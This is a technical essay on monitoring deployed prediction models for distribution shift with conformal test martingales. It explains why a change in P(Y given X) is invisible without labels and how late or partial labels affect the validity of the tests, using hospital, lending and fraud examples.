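Suppose two hospitals receive identical patient records and use identical random numbers, but at one of them the same records now go with a much higher risk of sepsis. Both tests use only the records and the random numbers, so their martingales have the same capital after every patient.

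A larger archive helps to detect a small change in the inputs, but if only the labels' dependence on the inputs changes, power cannot exceed α for an archive of any size. A better embedding or bet only replaces g with another function of the same data, so the same limit applies. A CUSUM rule with an average run length of 10,000 patients will still raise an alarm after 10,000 patients on average, as it would if nothing had changed.

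Since at least Zliobaite's *Change with Delayed Labeling* (2010), researchers have asked when a change can be detected before the labels arrive. They agree that a change in P(Y given X) alone cannot be. Cobb and Van Looveren (2022), in *Towards Practicable Sequential Shift Detectors*, call such a change "unidentifiable" from the inputs, and Cloudera Fast Forward Labs' *Inferring Concept Drift Without Labeled Data* (2021) describes detecting it without labels as impossible.

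This limit is more serious than the blind spot of a single score, which another score can cure. In the example where Szabadváry moved the data into a separate cluster without any effect on the martingale, he could detect the move by adding a distance from the old mean to the score. In a sequel, Hallberg Szabadváry (2026), in *Information-Geometric Blind Spots of Conformal Test Martingales*, splits the KL divergence between two distributions into a part that the score reveals and a part that it hides. The same rule splits the divergence between old and new input-label pairs:

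KL(pairs) = KL(inputs) + average KL(labels given the input)

A player who sees only inputs can gain at most the first term per observation, even with an ideal score and an ideal bet. When only P(Y given X) changes, the first term is zero, no matter how large the second term is.

### A rule that flips

Let X be uniform on [0,1], and let Y be 1 when X is above 0.5 and 0 otherwise. A model has learned this rule perfectly. Then the rule flips, so that Y is 1 when X is 0.5 or below. Here are four possible inputs:

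| Input | Model's prediction | Label under the old rule | Label under the new rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.12 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 0.47 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 0.66 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 0.81 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The model's error rate goes from 0 to 100%, but the inputs are still uniform, so the p-values of an input-only martingale are too. If each label instead flipped with probability 30%, the model would be wrong 30% of the time, with the inputs unchanged. The inputs are therefore compatible with any error rate from 0 to 100%.

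With labels, a test would detect the change almost at once. If the score is 1 for an error and 0 for a correct prediction, then after 1,000 correct predictions the first seven errors all have p-values below 0.01. The bet 2 − 2p multiplies the capital by at least 124 over those seven observations.

The model's outputs don't reveal the change, because they are calculated from the inputs alone. The model still predicts 1 for half of the inputs, and its confidence and entropy at each input stay the same. Solozobov (2026), in *Label-Free Detection of Governance Evidence Degradation in Risk Decision Systems*, checked this on 1.37 million loans from Lending Club, an American lending platform. He trained a model on the loans from 2008 and monitored its scores, confidence and entropy, along with the borrowers' data, for the next ten years. He then changed the recorded outcome of 3% of the loans in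 2009, rising to 25% from 2013 onwards. In every year, the readings were exactly the same as before he changed the outcomes. As he acknowledges, this had to happen because the monitoring doesn't use the outcomes, so the test only confirms that no outcomes had leaked into the monitoring software.

Solozobov also suggests watching for disagreement between several models, which he considers the most promising signal when an attacker changes the outcomes but keeps the inputs looking normal. But if the models are fixed and receive the same inputs, their disagreement is also a function of the input, so the proof applies to it too. Disagreement could reveal such an attack only if one of the models had been trained on new labels or used inputs that the others lacked.

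### Two meanings of concept shift

Vovk uses "concept shift" for a change in P(X given Y), and he has in mind problems where the label causes the input. For example, a disease causes symptoms, and the digit a writer intends causes the image. With handwritten digits, such a shift might occur if people start writing zeros differently or someone replaces the scanner.

A change of this kind usually does affect the inputs. With two classes,

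P(X) = P(Y = 1) · P(X given Y = 1) + P(Y = 0) · P(X given Y = 0)

so if one class starts to look different and nothing else changes, P(X) changes too. Suppose that 20% of the coughing patients at a clinic have Covid-19, and that 60% of those patients lose their sense of smell, compared with 5% of the others. Overall, 16% of patients report the symptom. If a new variant causes it in only 10% of cases, the overall figure falls to 6%, which a test on inputs can detect. The probability that a patient with the symptom has Covid-19 falls from 75% to 33%, so this is also a concept shift in the usual sense, a change in P(Y given X).

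The flipped rule is the exception because its changes cancel, leaving P(X) the same. Inputs with label 1 move from the upper half of the interval to the lower half, inputs with label 0 move the other way, and the two classes are equally common. If only 30% of labels were 1, the same exchange would raise the share of inputs above 0.5 from 30% to 70%.

Label shift usually changes P(Y given X), even though it is not a concept shift in Vovk's sense. Evans and G'Sell (2020), in *Sequential changepoint detection in classification data under label shift*, point out that label shift changes the best classification rule, and they design a test that detects it in unlabelled data. Suppose a pattern appears in 40% of septic patients' records and in 10% of other patients' records. If the share of septic patients rises from 10% to 20%, the share of records with the pattern rises from 13% to 16%, and the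 probability that a patient with the pattern is septic rises from 31% to 50%.

The hospital might instead have admitted more patients with that pattern, each with the same 31% risk as before. The inputs would look the same in both cases. Evans and G'Sell can attribute the change to label shift because they assume that P(X given Y) is constant.

Other terms can also mislead. *One or Two Things We know about Concept Drift* (2023) notes that some authors call any abrupt change a concept shift. *On the Hardness and Necessity of Supervised Concept Drift Detection* (Hinder, Vaquet and colleagues, 2023) calls a change in P(Y given X) "real drift" and a change in P(X) "virtual drift". It describes a detector as unsupervised if it looks for a change in P(X) or in the joint distribution of inputs and labels, although the latter requires labels. It reports that some unsupervised detectors are universal,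 meaning that with enough data they work for any distribution. This doesn't contradict the proof above, because such a detector can find real drift only if it reads the labels or the inputs change too.

### Outcomes that return as inputs

The proof requires the distribution of the whole sequence of inputs to stay the same, which is a stronger condition than each input's distribution staying the same. Suppose that in the flipped-rule example each record also includes the previous observation's label. That label is 0 or 1 with equal probability under both rules, so each record on its own has the same distribution as before. But the record after an input above 0.5 used to contain a 1, and now it contains a 0. A test that compares consecutive records can detect this change because each record includes the previous input's label, which has arrived late.

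Medical histories and credit files also reveal earlier outcomes, though usually more slowly. Suppose one record in ten belongs to a patient with a recent earlier stay, and the risk of sepsis doubles from 5% to 10%. The share of records that mention a recent case of sepsis eventually rises from 0.5% to 1%. Even an ideal bet on this share would typically need about 2,400 patients to raise the capital from 1 to 100, counting only from when patients treated after the change start to return.

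An alarm would show that more records mention sepsis. The risk may have risen, or more former sepsis patients may have chosen this hospital. Returning patients' records also resemble their earlier ones, so an alarm could occur even if neither the risk nor patients' choice of hospital has changed.

### Two changes at once

In practice, P(X) and P(Y given X) often change together, and some label-free methods depend on this. Tan, Shih and colleagues (2025) say their algorithm in *Flexible and Efficient Drift Detection without Labels* detects concept drift accurately without labels. *On the Reliable Detection of Concept Drift from Streaming Unlabeled Data* (2017) has a similar aim, and Solozobov notes that its method tracks P(Y given X) only approximately. If such a method uses only inputs and predictions, the proof implies that any drift it detects must have changed the distribution of the inputs.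 *Time to Retrain?* (2024) explains the usual assumption that the two distributions tend to change at the same time.

An alarm in this situation shows that P(X) has changed, but not whether P(Y given X) changed with it. In another part of his loan experiment, Solozobov added random noise to borrowers' incomes and two other measurements, then ran the monitors once with the original outcomes and once with up to 20% of the outcomes reversed. The readings were identical in both runs. Every monitor was over its threshold from 2012 onwards even without added noise, because the borrowers and lending standards had changed a good deal since 2008.

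An unsupervised detector can easily seem to find real drift when that drift coincides with a change in the inputs. Hinder and colleagues built streams from six datasets in which the one real drift always coincided with such a change. The unsupervised detector ShapeDD raised an alarm at the real drift in 66% to 100% of runs, depending on the dataset. It also raised alarms at more than half of the points where only the inputs had changed.

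How strongly an alarm indicates concept shift therefore depends on how often the two changes occur together. Suppose that in any month there is a 2% chance that only P(X) changes, a 2% chance that both change and a 1% chance that only P(Y given X) changes. Suppose also that the monitor detects every change in P(X) and raises a false alarm in 1% of the months without one. The probability of a concept shift in a given month is then 3% before the monitor's result is known, about 41% after an alarm and about 1% if there is no alarm. These results depend on the assumed frequencies, which the hospital could estimate only from past changes for which it had labels.

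Cobb and Van Looveren argue that, unless there is reason to think P(X) stays exactly the same, it is a weaker assumption that a change will be identifiable from the inputs. That is reasonable as far as it goes, since exact cancellation is probably rare. But the trace may be too faint to be useful. Let d be the total variation distance between the old and new inputs, which is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions give to any event. For independent inputs, the chance of an alarm within n observations of the change is then at most

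α + n · d

With α = 1% and d = 0.0001, this is 11% after 1,000 patients, even if the model has become wrong about every one of them.

Separating the two changes requires labels, but it is hard even with them. Hinder and colleagues prove that P(Y given X) has stayed the same exactly when the label is independent of time, given the input. No test of this conditional independence works for every distribution. One difficulty is that with detailed records, two patients almost never have exactly the same input, so the hospital can't directly compare old and new outcomes at the same X. It has to assume that patients with similar records have similar risks, or restrict the distributions in some other way.

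### A variable nobody recorded

Whether a change counts as covariate shift or concept shift can depend on what the input includes. In an example from Cloudera Fast Forward Labs, a clothing shop's customer moves from the tropics to Alaska, so the relevant recommendations change from light clothing to warm clothing. Cloudera describes this as a change in P(Y given X) with no change in P(X), but lists the customer's location among the inputs. If the shop records her new address, the input has changed, and a rule that takes location into account may still be correct. If the shop doesn't know that she has moved, the same event is a concept shift that doesn't change the inputs.

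The new microbial strain is similar. If H is the strain,

P(Y given X) = Σ P(Y given X, H = h) · P(H = h given X)

where the sum runs over all the strains. Suppose that a child with a certain record has a 2% risk of sepsis with the old strain and a 12% risk with the new one. If the new strain grows from none of these cases to 40% of them, the child's risk rises from 2% to 6%, although the risk with each strain is the same as before. A test on the original records can't detect this. If the hospital adds a laboratory test for the strain to every record, the new strain becomes a change in the inputs, and a martingale that scores the laboratory result can detect it within a few patients.

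That alarm would show only that a new strain had arrived, and a harmless strain would raise it too. To know that the risk had tripled, the hospital would need outcomes from patients infected with the new strain, perhaps from another hospital where it had appeared earlier.

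## Does a change in the inputs mean that the model's errors have grown?

An alarm from an input-only martingale rejects the hypothesis that the new inputs are like the old ones. It doesn't show that the model has become less accurate, because a change in the inputs can raise or lower the error rate.

Suppose half of a hospital's patients are 60 or older. The model is wrong for 35% of them and 5% of the younger patients. Now the share of older patients changes, while the mix of records within each age group and the risk associated with each record stay the same.

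| Share of patients aged 60 or older | Average error |
|---|---|
| 50% (before the change) | 0.5 × 5% + 0.5 × 35% = 20% |
| 20% | 0.8 × 5% + 0.2 × 35% = 11% |
| 80% | 0.2 × 5% + 0.8 × 35% = 29% |

The KL divergence between the new and old age distributions is 0.19 for both changes. With the ideal bet and a large reference set, the capital would typically grow from 1 to 100 after about 24 patients, whether the error had nearly halved or risen by almost half.

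Let r(x) be the model's expected error on patients with record x. The average error is the average of r(X) over the patients who arrive. A covariate shift changes how often each record occurs but does not change r, while a concept shift can change r. A hospital that knew r could work out from the inputs how any covariate shift affects the average error. In practice it has to estimate r from old labels, which may not include patients with records like the new ones.

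Podkopaev and Ramdas simulated such a gap. Points near the centre of a circle had one label and points near its edge had the other. The old data covered only a third of the edge, so a straight line separated the two labels well. When points began to arrive from all around the edge, the line put many of them on the wrong side, even though the labelling rule had not changed. The old error rate did not reflect these mistakes, because no old points came from the rest of the edge.

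### Tracking the error itself

With labels, the hospital can test the error directly. Podkopaev and Ramdas propose an alarm that goes off only when the error exceeds its old value by more than a tolerance ε, which the user chooses. Their method works for any bounded measure of error and has three steps.

1. Use labelled data from before deployment to compute an upper bound U on the old error. This bound holds with probability at least 1 − δ₁.
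2. After each new label, compute a lower bound Lₜ on the average error since deployment. These bounds form a confidence sequence, which means that the chance that any of them is ever wrong is at most δ₂.
3. Raise the alarm if Lₜ > U + ε.

A false alarm can happen only if one of the bounds is wrong, so its probability is at most δ₁ + δ₂. The new observations must be independent, but their distribution may keep drifting. A drift that leaves the average error within the tolerance does not count as a change.

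The lower bound Lₜ can come from betting. To test whether the average error is at most m, a player multiplies her capital by 1 + λ(Z − m) after each label, where Z is the latest error and λ, between 0 and 1/m, is the size of her bet. If the average error is at most m, she can't make money on average. Lₜ is the smallest m at which her capital has not yet reached 1/δ₂. This bound assumes that the average error is constant after deployment, so Podkopaev and Ramdas use a different one for drifting data.

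Such a test gives a more useful result, but it needs far more data. Suppose that the share of older patients has risen to 80% and the hospital tolerates an increase in error of 5 percentage points. Even if the hospital knew that the old error was exactly 20%, the ideal bet against an error of at most 25% would typically need about 1,100 labels to reach 100. With no tolerance, it would need about 200. The input-only martingale needed 24 patients and no labels.

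A period of low error also delays the alarm, because Lₜ refers to the average error since deployment. If the error was 20% for the first 1,000 patients and is 29% from then on, the average passes 25% only after another 1,250 patients. As a remedy, Podkopaev and Ramdas mention starting a new test at every time step, which is similar to the restarts described earlier. The guarantee then becomes an average run length of at least 1/δ, where δ is the false-alarm limit of each test.

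In their experiments on images, visible change was a poor predictor of harm. They trained a small network on clean handwritten digits and then gave it distorted ones, with a tolerance of 10 percentage points. Moving the digit within the image was the only distortion that was consistently harmful, although it is arguably the mildest to a person. In another experiment, a model gave a set of possible labels for each photograph. Of three levels of fog, only the densest consistently made the sets miss the true label more often than the tolerance allowed.

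Conformal martingales don't distinguish harmful drift from harmless drift, even when their scores use labels. In one simulation by Podkopaev and Ramdas, the share of one class drifted from 10% to 45%, which was harmless to the classifier. In another, it drifted from 50% to 85%, which was harmful. The martingales behaved similarly in both. This is not surprising, because both were cold starts and the two drifts were equally large and fast.

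### Putting estimated errors in place of true ones

A hospital that is still waiting for its labels could try to predict the errors. In *Sequential Harmful Shift Detection Without Labels*, Amoukou, Bewley and colleagues (2024) train a second model, the error estimator, to predict from an input how wrong the first model will be. Its estimates are too poor to put into the risk tracker as if they were true errors. In experiments on tables of data, the estimator explained less than 30% of the variation in the true errors, so the researchers use it only to separate high errors from low ones.

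1. Train the estimator on labelled data that the main model has not seen.
2. On further labelled data, choose a cut-off for the true error, above which an error counts as high, and a cut-off for the estimated error, above which the monitor flags the input. Consider only pairs of cut-offs for which at most 20% of flagged inputs have a low true error. Among these, choose the pair that catches the largest share of the high errors.
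3. After deployment, compute a lower bound on the share of inputs flagged so far, again with a confidence sequence.
4. Subtract the share of old inputs that the monitor flagged wrongly, with a margin for sampling error. Raise the alarm if the result exceeds an upper bound on the share of old inputs that it flagged correctly, plus the tolerance.

The limit on false alarms depends on one demanding assumption, that wrongly flagged inputs never make up a larger share of all inputs than they did in the old data. Suppose the monitor flags 10% of old inputs and is wrong about 15% of those, so wrong flags make up 1.5% of all inputs. If flagged inputs become twice as common and nothing else changes, wrong flags double to 3%. The method would then estimate that high errors rose by 10 percentage points, when they actually rose by 8.5. Amoukou and colleagues report that the assumption held for about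 half of the shifts they studied. In the other half, the share of wrong flags often exceeded its old level by less than one percentage point.

They tested the method on two kinds of shift. For the first, they used datasets on house prices, bicycle hire, credit and health. They removed most or all of one subgroup from the main model's training data and then gradually brought it back after deployment. For the second, they used US census data to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000. They trained a model on 2014 data from one state and deployed it on data from the other states from 2014 to 2018.

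| Shift | Method | Harmful shifts detected | Share of alarms that were false |
|---|---|---|---|
| Returning subgroup | Cut-offs | 83% | 11% |
| Returning subgroup | Estimates used directly | 67% | 41% |
| Other states and years | Cut-offs | 48% | 1.9% |
| Other states and years | Estimates used directly | 1% | 19% |

The last column depends partly on how many of the tested shifts were harmful, so it is not the chance of a false alarm in a stream without harm. In the subgroup experiments, a shift counted as harmful if the same method would have raised an alarm with the true errors. This made 2,971 of the 7,273 shifts harmful for the cut-off method and 1,218 for the other, so the first two rows do not compare the methods on the same task. In the census experiment, any increase in error, however small, counted as harmful, which may explain some of the missed shifts. The cut-off method's alarms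 in that experiment came on average about 430 observations after the shift.

The subgroup experiments also favour an error estimator. Amoukou and colleagues describe removing the subgroup only from the main model's training data, so the estimator could apparently learn from labelled examples of it. A hospital that starts admitting a new kind of patient has no labelled examples of those patients.

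Above all, the estimator is a fixed function of the input, so a pure concept shift does not change its output. If a new strain raises the error among patients under 60 from 5% to 35%, the hospital's true error rises from 20% to 35%, but the average estimate stays at 20%. The estimate can also be too high. Suppose older patients rise to 80% of admissions, but better treatment changes their outcomes so that the model is wrong about only 5% of them. The average estimate rises to 29%, although the true error has fallen to 5%.

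### Disagreement and uncertainty

Another approach is to look for inputs whose correct labels remain uncertain given the old labels. Detectron, a method from 2022, trains a second classifier to match the deployed model on the old data while disagreeing with it as much as possible on the new inputs. In the circle example, the second classifier could follow the curve where the deployed model follows a straight line, and their disagreement would reveal the problem.

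But disagreement doesn't show which model is wrong. Amoukou and colleagues give the example of a perfect classifier whose inputs move to a region that the old data did not cover. The classifier is still right about every input, but another classifier can fit the old data and disagree with it there. In their experiments on the health data, Detectron raised an alarm in 1,493 of 1,700 batches that had 1,000 observations each and no shift. In batches of 2,000 with a shift, it detected 96% of the harmful shifts, but 61% of its alarms were false. The error estimator detected 40% of the harmful shifts, and 2% of its alarms were false.

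Nguyen, Shui and colleagues (2025), in *Reliably detecting model failures in deployment without labels*, also use disagreement. They report that their algorithm, D3M, raises few false alarms under harmless shifts, and they tested it on a large set of hospital records. Their theoretical results give an amount of data that is enough to detect a harmful shift with high probability, but this guarantee cannot hold for a pure concept shift.

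A model's own uncertainty can replace an error estimator. *Monitoring Risks in Test-Time Adaptation* (2025) does this for models that keep adapting to unlabelled inputs after deployment. Its alarm uses a confidence sequence for the share of inputs whose uncertainty exceeds a threshold. Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts*, object that such methods rely on hard-to-check assumptions about the model's calibration, meaning how well its confidence matches how often it is right.

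Zhang and colleagues compared this label-free alarm with two others on photographs that became steadily noisier. The model's average error passed the limit at step 600. A tracker with one labelled image per step raised an alarm at about step 800. Their own method, which added 15 unlabelled images per step and used the true labels to correct errors in the predicted ones, raised one at about step 760. The label-free alarm did not go off during the run. The comparison allowed up to a 25% chance of a false alarm, which is generous.

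### When only the label frequencies change

Label shift allows a more exact inference. As long as P(X given Y) stays the same, the classifier's outputs reveal how much the proportions of the classes have changed. Evans and G'Sell build a test on this. Let π be the old share of patients with the disease, π′ the new share and A(x) the predicted probability that a patient with record x has it. The likelihood ratio of the new inputs to the old ones is then

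λ(x) = (1 − π′)/(1 − π) + [ π′/π − (1 − π′)/(1 − π) ] · A(x)

provided that A(x) is the true probability before the change. For a rise from 30% to 68%, this is about 0.46 + 1.81 · A(x). A patient with a predicted probability of 0.9 multiplies the evidence by 2.1, and one with a probability of 0.1 multiplies it by 0.64.

If the predictions average 30% before the change, λ averages 1, so it is a fair bet. A conformal martingale doesn't need that condition. Evans and G'Sell use λ in a CUSUM rule. If the new share is unknown, they average over a range of possible values.

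They tried the rule on records of 5,720 feverish patients aged 15 or younger from three Vietnamese hospitals, 30% of whom had dengue. They simulated an outbreak by resampling the patients so that 68% had dengue. With an average of 500 patients between false alarms, the rule took about 26 patients to detect the outbreak using the classifier's probabilities, 19 using a rapid antigen test and 12 using the true diagnosis. Few methods that work without labels have a delay this close to that of a test with labels.

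An outbreak doesn't always make a classifier much worse. When Evans and G'Sell converted the probabilities into yes-or-no predictions with a cut-off of 0.33, the classifier recognised 70% of dengue patients and 82% of the others. Under label shift these rates stay the same, so the overall error can be calculated:

before: 0.30 × 30% + 0.70 × 18% = 21.6%

after: 0.68 × 30% + 0.32 × 18% = 26.2%

The share of positive predictions rises from 34% to 53%. But a different virus that causes similar symptoms could produce the same 53% without any increase in dengue. The share of dengue patients would still be 30%, but the classifier would wrongly give a positive prediction for 46% of the others instead of 18%, and its error would be 41%. A hospital could not distinguish the two cases from the yes-or-no predictions alone, and if it assumed label shift, it would conclude that the error was only 26%.

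Violating the assumption can also hide a change. In a simulation with two normally distributed classes, Evans and G'Sell raised the share of one class from 40% to 70%. When P(X given Y) stayed the same, detection took an average of 29 observations. When the centres of the two classes also moved towards and past each other, it took 541, longer than the average of 500 between false alarms. A general-purpose test on the same classifier outputs took 177.

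### What an operator can conclude

After an alarm from an input-only martingale, the hospital can find out which groups of patients have become more common and weight the old error rates by the groups' new shares. The result might be an estimated error rate of 29% if the risk for each kind of record is unchanged. If the estimate is high, or if the old data did not cover patients like the new ones, the hospital has good reason to obtain the new patients' outcomes first. An alarm from an error estimator means that inputs like those the model used to get wrong have become more common. Only the risk tracker's alarm, which uses true labels, establishes that the average error has exceeded the tolerance, with a known chance of a false alarm.

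An input-only martingale that has raised no alarm provides some reassurance about covariate shift. In the hospital from the first example, a change of 5 percentage points in the share of older patients would alter the average error by only 1.5 points. With the ideal bet and a large reference set, the martingale would typically detect such a change in under 1,000 patients. If it has raised no alarm after several thousand, a change in age alone is unlikely to have altered the average error by much more than 1.5 points. The lack of an alarm is no evidence against a concept shift. The risk tracker could detect harm from a concept shift, but it may have raised no alarm only because too few labels have arrived.

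## How can labels be tested when they arrive late, or only for some inputs?

As labels arrive, the hospital can run a second martingale on the completed pairs of records and outcomes, alongside the one on the inputs. Whether the second martingale's limit on false alarms holds depends on why some labels arrive sooner than others.

### Four kinds of lag

It is simplest to count time in inputs, so that input i arrives at time i. Its label arrives at time oᵢ, its lag is oᵢ − i, and oᵢ is infinite if the label never comes. At time t the hospital knows the labels of all inputs with oᵢ ≤ t. Prati and de Faria (2026), in *A Temporal Algebraic Framework for Data Stream Evaluation Under Delayed Labels*, use a similar notation and add an indicator for whether anyone ever supplies the label. Four cases behave differently:

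- The lag is fixed, so oᵢ = i + d for every input. For example, the hospital reviews every chart after ten days.
- The lag is random but unrelated to the patient's record and outcome, as when charts wait in a queue of unpredictable length.
- The lag depends on the label. A bank usually learns of a fraud sooner than it can be sure that a payment was honest.
- Labels exist only for audited inputs, which someone has selected for checking.

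A lag measured in days must be converted to a number of inputs, d. If a hospital sees 50 patients a day and its labels arrive ten days late, d = 500.

### A fixed lag only postpones the alarm

With a fixed lag of d steps, the pairs are completed in the order the inputs came, so the player sees the same p-values as she would with instant labels, but d steps later. If Mₙ is her capital after n pairs, her capital at time t is Mₜ₋d instead of Mₜ. The chance that her capital ever reaches 100 is unchanged, so the guarantee still holds.

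If labels arrive d = 500 inputs late and the test needs 120 pairs from after the change, it raises the alarm 620 inputs after the change. A better bet that needed only 60 pairs would reduce this to 560. Halving the lag instead would reduce it to 370, so a hospital in this position should probably spend its effort on faster chart reviews.

In *Causal Parametric Drift Simulation*, Lafrance, Khoury and Tremblay (2026) simulated a label lag longer than most of the experiment. Their classifier used survey answers to predict whether a technology worker had sought treatment for a mental-health condition. Over 20 steps, they gradually halved the strength of the link between mental health interfering with work and seeking treatment. This changed P(Y given X) but not P(X), and none of their input monitors gave a reliable alarm.

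They also ran a detector that used labels. It was a simple rule, not a conformal test, and it raised an alarm when precision, the share of positive predictions that are correct, was more than 5 percentage points below its starting value of 78%. Each step had 500 observations, so at 300 observations a day, a lag of a week was about 4 steps and a lag of a month was 18.

| Label lag | First alarm |
|---|---|
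| None | step 6 |
| One week | step 10 |
| One month | none in 20 steps |
| One year | none in 20 steps |

The detector raised no alarm with the month's lag because the simulation ended too soon. At step 20, the newest available labels came from step 2, when the link had lost only 5% of its strength. In a longer simulation with the same data, the alarm would have come at step 24, about 40 days after the start. Lafrance and colleagues consider a lag of a year the most realistic for mental-health outcomes. With that lag, by the same arithmetic, the alarm would have come at step 225.

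The exact steps matter less than the differences between them. With instant labels, the detector raised an alarm at step 6, none at steps 7 to 9, and one at every step from 10 onwards. With about 270 positive predictions per step, sampling error alone would produce a 5-point fall in roughly 2% of steps, even if we treat the starting value as exact, so the chance of a false alarm over 20 steps without a change would be about a third. A martingale would limit this chance, but a month's lag in the labels would delay its alarm by the same 9,000 observations.

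### Random lags mix old and new pairs

If lags are random, a later patient's label may arrive before an earlier patient's. The hospital can still process the pairs in order of arrival, as long as the lags are independent of the records and outcomes. To see why, suppose we know all the lags. They determine the order in which the pairs are completed, but they are independent of the pairs' contents, so the pairs are still exchangeable. Rearranging exchangeable pairs into an order chosen without looking at them leaves them exchangeable. Since this holds for any set of lags, it also holds when the lags are random.

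The argument doesn't require the lags to be independent of each other or to have a stable distribution. A backlog over Christmas causes no false alarms if it delays all kinds of cases equally. The test also stays valid if some labels never arrive, because a subset of exchangeable pairs chosen without regard to their contents is exchangeable too. Prati and de Faria similarly note that if neither the model nor the label affects the delay or which labels arrive, an estimate of the model's performance from the labels so far is merely out of date.

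After a change, however, pairs from before it keep arriving among the new ones. Suppose that every lag from 0 to 1,000 inputs is equally likely, so the average is 500. When 100 inputs have arrived since the change, only about 10% of the incoming labels belong to patients from after it, so the player sees an abrupt change as a gradual one. For a modest change, the best linear bet gains in proportion to the square of the share of labels from after the change. A test that would need 120 undiluted pairs to raise the alarm then takes about 710 inputs, compared with 620 for a fixed lag of 500.

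### Slow and lazy teachers

The literature on conformal prediction with late or missing labels calls the source of the labels a teacher. Gammerman and Vovk (2008), in *Hedging Predictions in Machine Learning*, give the example of a mail sorting centre that uses an algorithm to read zip codes. The algorithm would be pointless if a person had to supply the right answer for every envelope. A lazy teacher might check only every tenth envelope, while a slow teacher checks them after a delay, during which local post offices can report mistakes. Vovk, Gammerman and Shafer (2022) discuss both as weak teachers in *Conformal Prediction*, a chapter of their textbook.

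The main published result is about prediction sets, not martingales. A conformal predictor outputs a set of possible labels that should miss the true one with a chosen probability ε, such as 5%. Suppose that feedback arrives at steps n₁, n₂, n₃ and so on, and that the predictor uses only the examples whose labels it knows. If the examples are independent draws from one distribution, the long-run share of misses converges in probability to ε for every ε if and only if

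nₖ / nₖ₋₁ → 1

Nouretdinov and Vovk (2003), in *Criterion of Calibration for Transductive Confidence Machine with Limited Feedback*, call this kind of condition "very weak". Checking every tenth envelope satisfies it. So does feedback at steps 1, 4, 9, 16 and so on, which gives only 1,000 labels in the first million steps. Feedback at steps 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on does not, because the ratio between successive feedback steps stays at 2. Each time the number of steps doubles, half of all predictions so far have relied on the same few labels, so an unrepresentative sample can affect half of the results at once.

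A martingale on completed pairs doesn't need this condition. With feedback at steps 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on, it would make only 20 bets in the first million steps, but each would be fair, so scarce labels slow the test without making it invalid. The condition concerns only when labels arrive, not which cases they belong to, so meeting it doesn't protect against one kind of label always coming first.

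### When one label arrives before the other

Suppose a bank processes 100 payments a day, 2 of them fraudulent. It confirms a fraud after 60 days, when the customer's complaint has gone through, but counts a payment as honest only after 90 days without a complaint. It starts with an archive of 1,000 completed pairs, 20 of them frauds. To keep the arithmetic simple, suppose also that the score is the model's error and that every fraud scores higher than every honest payment.

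For the first 60 days no labels arrive. For the next 30 days, every label that arrives is a fraud. The k-th fraud can have at most 20 + k scores at or above its own, including itself, among 1,000 + k pairs, so its p-value is at most

(20 + k) / (1,000 + k)

For the first seven frauds this is between 0.021 and 0.027. The bet 2 − 2p multiplies the capital by at least 108 over those seven, so the alarm goes off on the fourth day of arriving labels, even though neither the payments nor the fraudsters have changed. Without the archive the problem would appear later, on day 90, when the first honest payments would score below all 60 frauds confirmed so far and a bet on large p-values would increase the capital.

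From day 90 onwards the daily labels contain the usual 2% of frauds, but the bias can return whenever the number of payments grows. Suppose the number of payments doubles on day 200 while the fraud rate stays the same. From day 260 the bank confirms 4 frauds a day, but until day 290 it still confirms only 98 honest payments a day. For that month, frauds make up 3.9% of the labels instead of 2%. Prati and de Faria describe the same bias in estimates of performance, where the labels that have arrived over-represent the class confirmed first.

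### Waiting for the slowest label

The safest remedy is to process the pairs in the order of their inputs. The bank then processes the payment of 1 March before the payment of 2 March, even if it receives the second one's label first. The capital after n pairs is the same as it would have been with instant labels, though the bank may have to wait longer to calculate it. The probability that the capital ever reaches 100 is therefore still at most 1%, however the lags are related to labels or inputs.

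The drawback is that no pair can be tested until all earlier pairs are complete. This adds little delay for the bank, since nearly all payments take 90 days to label anyway. The delay is greater when lags vary widely. With lags spread evenly from 0 to 1,000 inputs, the test that needs 120 pairs would raise its alarm after about 1,080 inputs, instead of 710 if it used pairs in order of arrival. If one payment in a thousand led to a court case that lasted a year, the bank would have such a payment about every ten days, and the whole test would run nearly a year late. If even one label never arrived, the test would stop permanently.

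The bank could solve this by labelling every payment as fraud, honest or unresolved after exactly 90 days and ignoring any later news in the test. All labels then have the same lag, and the guarantee holds if payments are exchangeable together with the times they take to be resolved. The guarantee also holds under this condition if the bank drops the unresolved payments instead. Either way, an alarm may mean only that the complaints department has become slower, which changes how many payments are unresolved after 90 days and perhaps which ones.

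Lenders can often choose a label that will be known by the deadline. For example, whether a loan defaulted within its first twelve months is known for every loan once it is twelve months old. A test that processes these labels in the order of the loans keeps its guarantee, but it can't detect a change that affects only later defaults.

Prati and de Faria estimate a model's performance by filling in missing labels instead of waiting for them. If the model, after calibration, gives a payment a 3% probability of fraud, the payment counts as 0.03 of a fraud until its real label replaces the estimate. How biased the result is depends on how well the probabilities are calibrated. In their experiments, the method recovered recall (the share of true cases that the model finds) in some real settings, but it only partly corrected precision.

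Like the error estimates described earlier, such stand-ins don't respond to a concept shift until real labels arrive. Prati and de Faria also point out that if the lag is longer than the window of recent inputs under evaluation, the estimate depends entirely on the model's own predictions. Ville's inequality gives no guarantee for a martingale that treats stand-ins as labels, because its p-values mix estimated scores with real ones.

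### Ranking only within each label

A bank that doesn't want to wait can compare frauds only with frauds and honest payments only with honest payments. Vovk gives the p-value for this. With scores that are large for strange observations, it is

pₙ = ( #{i : yᵢ = yₙ and sᵢ > sₙ} + θₙ · #{i : yᵢ = yₙ and sᵢ = sₙ} ) / #{i : yᵢ = yₙ}

where yᵢ is the label of the i-th pair. The only difference from the ordinary p-value is that every count includes only pairs with the same label as the new one.

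Vovk proves that these p-values are independent and uniform if, given the sequence of labels, inputs with the same label are exchangeable among themselves. This condition is weaker than exchangeability because it allows the labels to come in any order. In his handwriting example, one "a" may be interchangeable with another, whatever the order of the letters.

The theorem does not deal with lags explicitly, but a short deduction extends it to them. If the lag depends only on the label and on chance, the order of arrival gives no information that distinguishes one fraud from another, or one honest payment from another. Frauds are therefore exchangeable among themselves in the order of their arrival, and so are honest payments, so the theorem applies. In the example, the first seven frauds are now compared with the 20 archived frauds and have ordinary p-values, so they give the player no advantage.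 The doubling of business on day 200 also does no harm.

This saves the bank the extra wait for the labels of honest payments. Suppose a change affects only frauds and the test needs 120 of them. They take 60 days to occur and the last takes another 60 to confirm, so the alarm comes after about 120 days. If the same test used the labels in the order of the inputs, the alarm would take about 150 days, because the test couldn't use a fraud until the labels of the honest payments before it had arrived.

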